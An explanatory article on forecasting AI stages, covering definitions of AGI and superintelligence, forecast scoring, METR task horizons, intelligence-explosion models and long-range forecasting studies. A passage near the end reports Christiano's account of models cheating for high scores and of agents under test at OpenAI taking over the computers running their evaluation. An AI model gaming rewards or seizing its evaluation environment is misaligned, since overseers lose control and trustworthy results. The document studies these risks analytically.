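# How reliable are forecasts of the later stages of AI development?

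## What are the stages of AI development, and how is a forecast judged?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often consist of a named stage and a date, such as general intelligence by 2030 or superintelligence by 2045. A stage is a level of capability, or of effect on society, that a forecaster expects AI to reach. Researchers, company heads, survey respondents and traders on prediction markets make such forecasts, and governments and investors plan around some of them. To judge how reliable the forecasts are, a reader needs to know what each stage means and how people score a forecast once the outcome is known.

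### Narrow AI, general intelligence and superintelligence

Most schemes divide AI development into three stages. Narrow AI does one clearly bounded task or a small set of them. For example, the computer Deep Blue played chess, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino-acid sequence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence does nearly all cognitive tasks far better than the best humans.

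The term AGI has never had one fixed meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing.

Longer lists circulate in the press. Technology Magazine's *The evolution of AI*, an undated article by five writers from the firm Fast Future, describes seven stages and has a timeline that starts with the years up to 2020. The first four stages are rule-based systems such as aircraft autopilots, chatbots and other systems that retain context, systems with expertise in a single domain, and "reasoning machines" with some grasp of beliefs and intentions. The fifth is self-aware systems, which the article equates with AGI, and the sixth is superintelligence.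 The seventh is "Singularity and Transcendence", in which people might connect their brains into a "hive mind". For the years from 2026 to 2035 and beyond, the article calls AGI a reasonable possibility, gives superintelligence a small chance, and considers the singularity unlikely. It also warns against assuming a smooth progression.

Most stages on this list describe what a machine can do, but the fifth adds self-awareness, for which no agreed test exists, and the seventh is largely about changes in human beings. Even if a machine did everything the writers expect of AGI, nobody could establish whether it had reached stage five.

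In its stricter mathematical sense, a "singularity" is a finite time at which a growing quantity goes to infinity. Under exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, a quantity x grows in proportion to itself and stays finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with x. In the simplest case, dx/dt = kx², the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) goes to infinity at t = 1/(kx₀). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AI systems that speed up AI research could in principle produce growth of this kind. They add that in finite systems frictions typically bend the curve into an S-shape long before the infinite point, and that people now use "singularity" for almost any rapid rise past human level.

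### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) give a more exact set of stages in *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI". They rate a system on two scales, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well the system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality has only two values, narrow and general.

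| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
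| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | none yet (this cell is superintelligence) |

The last column describes the chatbots of 2023 and is more dated than the definitions, because AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, and they leave out consciousness because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. A system qualifies when it can do the work, even if nobody has put it to use. Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant,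 so a very capable system could remain a tool.

To qualify for a level, a general system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks. The paper suggests that "most" means a very high percentage, probably below 100, but it gives no exact figure and proposes no test. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the breadth scale because they see generality as a matter of degree, and that they proposed five levels of it.

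Forecast dates for "AGI" vary widely, partly because people use the term for different levels of the ladder. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig maintained that the chatbots of the day were already AGI. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Legg defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris and colleagues place these definitions at Emerging, Virtuoso and Competent respectively.

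The definition of superintelligence is no more settled. In the 2023 paper, it means outperforming every individual human across a wide range of tasks. In the 2026 paper, Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. Legg co-wrote both papers, yet a system could meet the 2023 definition and fall far short of the 2026 one.

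Some scales define their stages by different criteria. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels, and the top one requires a system that can improve itself without human intervention. This criterion is about how the next system is produced, so a comparison with human percentiles would not show whether a system meets it.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

These ladders grade systems. They do not track what happens outside the laboratory, and many forecasts are really about that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, split the arrival of AGI into three events:

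- Capability existence is the first time a system with the given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment is the point at which widely used products or workflows include that ability.
- The onset of societal transformation is the point at which AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

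Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, while economists tend to forecast transformation. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The gaps between the events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the RAND team does not assume that the old gaps will hold. Their sequence is better supported than most ladders, since nobody can deploy a capability that does not exist. The first event is its weak point. Tests can establish performance on a narrow task, but the broad abilities that matter most may be hard to confirm in a laboratory, so people could still be arguing about whether AGI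 exists after it is in use.

### Why real systems fit a ladder badly

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a given stage assumes that systems go through the stages in order and that observers can tell when a system has reached one. Both assumptions are doubtful because existing systems are more advanced at some tasks than at others.

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". In *Phrase*, a note on the history of the expression, O'Toole (2026) traces "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024 and "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 paper. That paper reported a field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

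The pattern has persisted through large gains in capability. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) rates the coding ability of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, as superhuman, but reports that it failed repeatedly at a task involving chess endgames. Claude Code had already imported chess libraries that could have checked whether its proposed positions were valid, but it continued with the failing method without using them for that.

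The tasks on which AI is ahead of or behind people also change over time. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and Rader (2026) list graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software-engineering benchmarks among the tasks on which AI passed human expert baselines between 2023 and 2026. In their view, people still have a decisive advantage in long-horizon reliability, learning from few examples, physical action and genuinely novel problems. The advantage on novel problems already looks less secure, at least in mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI reported in 2026.

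An AI system that scored at the 99th percentile in nine mental abilities and at the 20th in a tenth would have a very high average. It might count as AGI under a rule that requires competence at most tasks, but not under one that requires competence in every ability. The date "AGI" arrives would then depend on how someone chose to combine the scores.

In response, Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single level with a profile based on tests of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. The profile would show what share of people a system outperforms in each faculty. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels use skilled adults, so "50th percentile" means different things in the two schemes. Nobody can yet draw the full profile reliably, because good tests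 are scarce for several faculties, including learning and attention.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also uses ten cognitive domains but adds up the scores into one percentage. Sarma and colleagues quote its scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. The total makes trends easy to plot but is less helpful for forecasting, because the missing points may be concentrated in a few abilities that are hard to improve, and strengths elsewhere can hide these gaps. A system may use one ability to work around the lack of another, and an observer who mistakes the workaround for real breadth will misjudge how far off AGI is.

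AI's uneven capabilities also blur the order of the stages. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. They see intelligence as a continuum, with AGI and superintelligence as convenient regions that have no sharp boundaries. The human standard for comparison also changes, because people can do more with better tools.

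### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score needs a question with a definite answer. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, refers to a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. The paper's own question about nuclear weapons was how likely a given country was to officially declare that it had them, with evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion. "AGI by 2030" fails the test until the forecaster adds a definition and a way to check it.

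Lead time is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. The forecasters in that study made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due only in 2022. In 1997, forecasters also answered questions about nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year forecasts will not come due until 2097.

The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. It has to cover the same length of time as the forecast, because risk accumulates. If an event has probability f each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a 1% yearly risk becomes 63.4% over a century. AGI has no base rate of its own, so a forecaster has to borrow one from a wider class of events, and others can dispute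 the choice.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. It also rewards honesty, because if the true probability is q, the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states exactly q.

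The score mixes two separate skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% come true. Discrimination is the skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Imagine 100 questions on which 10 events occur, and three people who answer them:

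| Forecaster | Answers | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on all 100 questions | perfect | none | 0.0900 |
| B | 40% on 20 questions, of which 8 come true; 2.5% on the other 80, of which 2 come true | perfect | good | 0.0675 |
| C | 80% on B's 20 questions; 2.5% on the other 80 | poor | good | 0.0995 |

A states the base rate every time, so A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know which ten events to prepare for. C sorts the questions exactly as well as B but scores worse than A because C is overconfident. A's score of 0.09 is well below the 0.25 that constant 50% answers would get, even though A knows nothing about the individual questions. A low Brier score is easy to get when events are rare, so the fair comparison is with the score from always stating the base rate.

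AI forecasts often come as a median date, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. If the forecast is scored at that year, it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event has happened. A useful test needs many questions and the rest of the distribution, such as the years by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% and a 90% chance. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts necessarily lack a track record on the arrival of AGI. A single unprecedented event cannot provide a track record by itself, because calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies, and the frequency of one event can only be 0% or 100%.

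## Which claims about AI's future are established, and which are speculative?

Forecasts about the later stages of AI often put claims with very different support side by side. A writer may move within one paragraph from what AI systems do now, which anyone can check, to what a superintelligence would do, which nobody can. Four questions help a reader tell such claims apart:

- Has anyone observed it?
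- Has someone independent checked the observation?
- Does a model with stated assumptions imply it?
- What observation would refute it?

A claim is established when people have observed what it describes and an independent party has checked it. It is theoretical when nobody has observed what it describes but it follows from a measured trend or from a model with explicit assumptions. A claim with neither kind of support is speculative. Many figures from AI companies are hard to classify because outsiders cannot inspect what the company observed. The table marks these as "reported", since an outside check could still establish them.

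| Claim | Observed? | Independent check? | Implied by a stated model? | What would refute it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models complete well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person hours | yes | yes | not needed | repeated failure on new tasks of the same kind | established |
| Capability has risen steadily with the computing power used in training | yes | yes, though data since 2024 are thin | yes | many models far from the fitted line | established |
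| AI does 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision | by the company | no | no | an audit that finds a lower share | reported |
| The same scaling relationship will hold at much larger sizes | no | no | yes | larger models that fall below the line | theoretical |
| AI research by AI will set off an intelligence explosion | no | no | yes, under some assumptions | AI does most of the research, yet progress slows | theoretical |
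| A mature superintelligence could cure ageing or solve any scientific problem | no | no | no | proof that a particular feat is impossible | speculative |
| A mature superintelligence would seek power, or would be benevolent | no | no | no tested model | nothing, until such a system exists | speculative |
| A mature superintelligence will exist by a given year | no | no | no tested model | the year passes without one | speculative |
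| AI will pass through a stage of self-awareness | no | no | no | nothing, without an agreed test | speculative |
| A singularity will transform human existence | no | no | no | nothing, unless the claim names a quantity and a date | speculative |

The labels describe how much evidence a claim has. They are not probabilities, and a speculative claim may turn out to be true.

### Benchmark results and task horizons

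The best-supported claims are about test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on this scale than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that leading individual benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into the training data of many models.

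METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale based on human working time. Its task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
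2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and relies on estimates for some tasks that lack reliable timings.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.

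The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system runs. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

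*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test suite has few tasks long enough for such a system. When METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or longer.

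The human completion times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A 60% cut would reduce a 16-hour horizon to 6.4 hours, still more than three times the original figure for o3. The growth in horizons is therefore much better supported than any single value.

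*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where leading models fell in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train its model for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets.

The results do not carry over to all work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight, and only about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. Even within software, models are compared with a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. AI agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR has established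 that leading models can do many hours' worth of well-specified technical work, but a date for AGI extrapolated from the trend is speculative.

### Scaling laws inside and outside the data

A scaling law is a fitted relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance. The best known, from 2022 and named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, relates a model's error in predicting text to the data and computing power ("compute") used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar relationship between compute and the ECI. Over many orders of magnitude, it is close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, and each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 15 more points.

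The trend line is an observation within the range of the data, but extending it requires a theory, because different formulas can fit the same past and imply different futures. One common assumption is that capability (C) equals the efficiency of the algorithms (A) times training compute (T), or C = A × T. Cunningham and colleagues give, as an extreme case, the alternative C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. The formulas give identical results as long as T is larger than A. If compute then stopped growing while researchers kept improving the algorithms, capability would rise without limit under the first formula but stop at T² under the second.

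There is some evidence that algorithms and compute depend on each other in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the first phase of training is about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because growing compute gave them a reason to look. Past data cannot show what they would have found if compute had not grown.

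### I. J. Good's argument

The idea that AI will move quickly from human level to superintelligence owes much to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has five parts, and the evidence for them differs a great deal:

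- **People can build an ultraintelligent machine.** There is no direct evidence for this. Existing systems surpass people at many activities, but the definition requires all of them. Good also thought that the designers would need to understand more about the brain or human thought, whereas recent progress owes much to larger amounts of compute and data.
- **Designing machines is an intellectual activity.** This is true but leaves something out. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An AI researcher, however clever, may have to wait for experiments to finish.
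- **An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.** This follows from the definition, provided that better machines are possible with the resources available. Today's systems give it partial support because they already help to build their successors.
- **There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.** This is theoretical, and it does not follow from the other parts.
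- **Human intelligence would be left far behind, and people would need to make no further inventions.** This is speculative, since it depends on everything above and on what the resulting machines would do.

Good also thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century, according to a quotation on SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects such predictions. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what would happen after someone builds the machine.

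The argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably". Suppose algorithms improve at a speed proportional to A^ε, where A is their current level and ε measures how much existing progress helps or hinders further progress. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(ε − 1). If ε is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, because each discovery makes the next one harder. If ε is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if ε is above 1, the growth rate rises. According to Cunningham and colleagues, economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which speed up the research. An explosion requires the two effects together to exceed 1, which is not guaranteed even if a machine can design a better machine.

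Accelerating growth need not lead to a mathematical singularity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that a singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Whether one occurs depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If every new generation of AI took at least a month, there could be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially.

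### Has self-improvement begun?

There is now some data on Good's feedback loop, most of it from AI companies. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

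Other figures point the same way but measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

- Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress.
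- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 managed 50%.
- The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI uses the systems, and only indirectly what they contribute.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in such figures, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets or modern programming languages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that takes part in research from a reliable, sustained process in which AI does most of the work of improving itself. Only AI's part in research has been documented.

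Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The 22 researchers are more cautious. They say preliminary evidence suggests that recursive self-improvement could compress years of progress into months, but that limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

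Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. The loop sustains itself only if the product of these two numbers and the effect of capability on research productivity exceeds 1, so each extra ECI point has to make research more than about 15% more productive (1/6.5). If productivity quadrupled while the ECI rose by 16 points, each point added about 9% (ln(4)/16), and the product is about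 0.56. On these numbers the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself, although the team thinks it is getting stronger.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of ten times. With the newer estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an effect of 9% exceeds it. But if the fourfold gain in productivity is too high, as they believe, the true effect is below 9%. They describe the calculation as very rough, and companies have published almost none of the spending data that would improve it.

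The most direct outside evidence came in November 2026, after METR had investigated Anthropic with access to internal information. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. About six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which was not enough to establish a doubling.

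METR's finding is a partial independent check on acceleration at one company, and it makes the company figures much harder to dismiss as marketing. But the estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one could still see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the part that matters most for what happens next. A doubling of speed is also compatible with the result from Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can speed up research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining, which is still theoretical.

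Experts disagree about how far the process will go. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the evidence but also have a greater stake in the answer.

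### Powers, motives and dates of a superintelligence

Claims about a mature superintelligence have much less evidence behind them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of asteroid mining, nuclear fusion and hydrogen fuel from seawater in a world with AGI. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious in a Google DeepMind report, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. They write that AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent and would not be certain to cure ageing or upload human brains. Greater intelligence might help with all of these, but nobody has a tested model of how much each depends on intelligence and how much on experiments, materials and time.

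There is more evidence about motives, but it comes from today's systems. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who co-invented a standard method of training language models on human feedback, discusses this evidence in a series of lectures. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties have sometimes led models to cheat more cleverly. He also describes an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computers that were running their evaluation. In his account, the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take full control. Such behaviour is a reason to study the risk now, but it does not show what a superintelligence would pursue, because developers might build and train one differently.

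A date for superintelligence is speculative even if it comes from a model, because the available measures lose their meaning beyond human ability. METR's task horizon, for example, requires a person who can complete the task, so it could not be used to grade a system on problems that no person can solve. A forecaster has to assume how the scale continues beyond that point, and no systems exist to test the assumption on.

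### Why the border moves

Some capabilities have moved from speculation to observation, a few of them quickly. Good wrote in 1965 that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination. Original mathematics was long an obvious example of the imaginative work he meant. In July 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #178* that Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a long-standing open problem about polynomial functions, by finding a counterexample. A counterexample is unusually good evidence because other people can check it by calculation. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Mathematicians still need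 to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, so this newsletter report alone does not establish the result.

The speed-up in AI research is another example. A 2025 METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times.

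The capabilities that have arrived produced results that people could easily check, so their arrival doesn't show that the remaining claims will also come true. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest on such tasks, and they describe a possible future in which old mathematical puzzles are solved but progress in messier fields is slow. One would therefore expect AI to prove a famous theorem whether it is heading toward a broad intelligence explosion or will stay uneven.

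Evidence changes the odds of a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Someone might give a broad intelligence explosion a 20% chance. If they think a major proof by AI is 90% likely when the explosion is coming and 80% likely when it is not, seeing the proof should raise their estimate only to about 22%. A large speed-up in messy laboratory work, with no extra staff or equipment, would be much stronger evidence, because it would be much less likely if AI progress were narrow.

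A list of barriers AI has broken leaves out those it hasn't. A fair count would cover every capability people once expected, including those that are late or have never appeared. When a sceptic turns out to be wrong about mathematics, that removes one argument against further progress, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine could cure ageing or when anyone will build a superintelligence.

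## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

People who forecast when AGI or superintelligence will arrive often look a decade or more ahead. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but researchers have compared old forecasts on other subjects, mainly world politics and technology, with what happened. "Long-range" has no agreed definition, according to EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, but some writers use it for ten years or more. Only a handful of studies cover such lead times. In studies that compared short and long lead times, accuracy fell as the lead time grew, steeply on some subjects and gently on others.

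### Nuclear weapons and national borders

The most careful evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who scored forecasts he had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups made forecasts about 21 countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, including Pakistan, Iran and Brazil. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would break away. Forecasters counted as experts on a subject if they had worked or published on it. The rest were well-educated generalists.

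The team compared both groups with two simple rules. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of such events that really happened. Nobody could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so the base-rate rule has the benefit of hindsight and is hard to beat. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

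| Subject and lead time | Experts | Non-experts | Base-rate rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

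Across all lead times, experts on nuclear proliferation had an average score of 0.034, better than the non-experts' 0.057. On borders, the experts did slightly worse than the non-experts, with 0.097 against 0.092, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The proliferation experts did better mainly because they were better at telling which countries would declare nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to do so and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. On borders, experts gave an average of only 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that did not.

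Error grew by about 0.002 a year on proliferation and 0.005 a year on borders. Some of this growth would occur whatever the forecasters' skill, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easier to score well on. The base-rate rule shows the size of this effect, since its error rose by 0.08 on both subjects between five and 25 years. Over the same span, the proliferation experts' error rose by only 0.03 and the border forecasters' by 0.09. At 25 years the proliferation experts still had half the error of the base-rate rule. The border forecasters' error was a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about 12% lower at 25.

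Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and forecasters had about a minute for each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who saw a 3% risk had to round it down to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The team also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. They concede that critics can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period of history. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons, so the evidence that experts can identify future nuclear powers rests on three cases.

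A nuclear war would also have changed the ranking of the forecasters. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, their average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. We can't tell from the outcome whether the experts judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

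Many forecasters also had trouble calculating how risk adds up over long periods. A 20% risk over five years, if it stays constant, becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by too little as the period lengthened. The proliferation experts came closest to the correct figures.

For periods longer than 25 years there are only extrapolations. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors at the three lead times and extended it. On that curve, shortly after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% every time, while the proliferation experts' forecasts are still better than that at 100 years. Three lead times are little evidence for a curve this long, and extending it assumes that the world keeps changing at the same rate.

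### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

*Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book, found that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates on questions about changes of leader, government policy and the economy. Both benchmarks are much harder to beat than chance. Many people are more pessimistic about expert forecasting because they take the book to show that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, a reading that Tetlock and colleagues reject.

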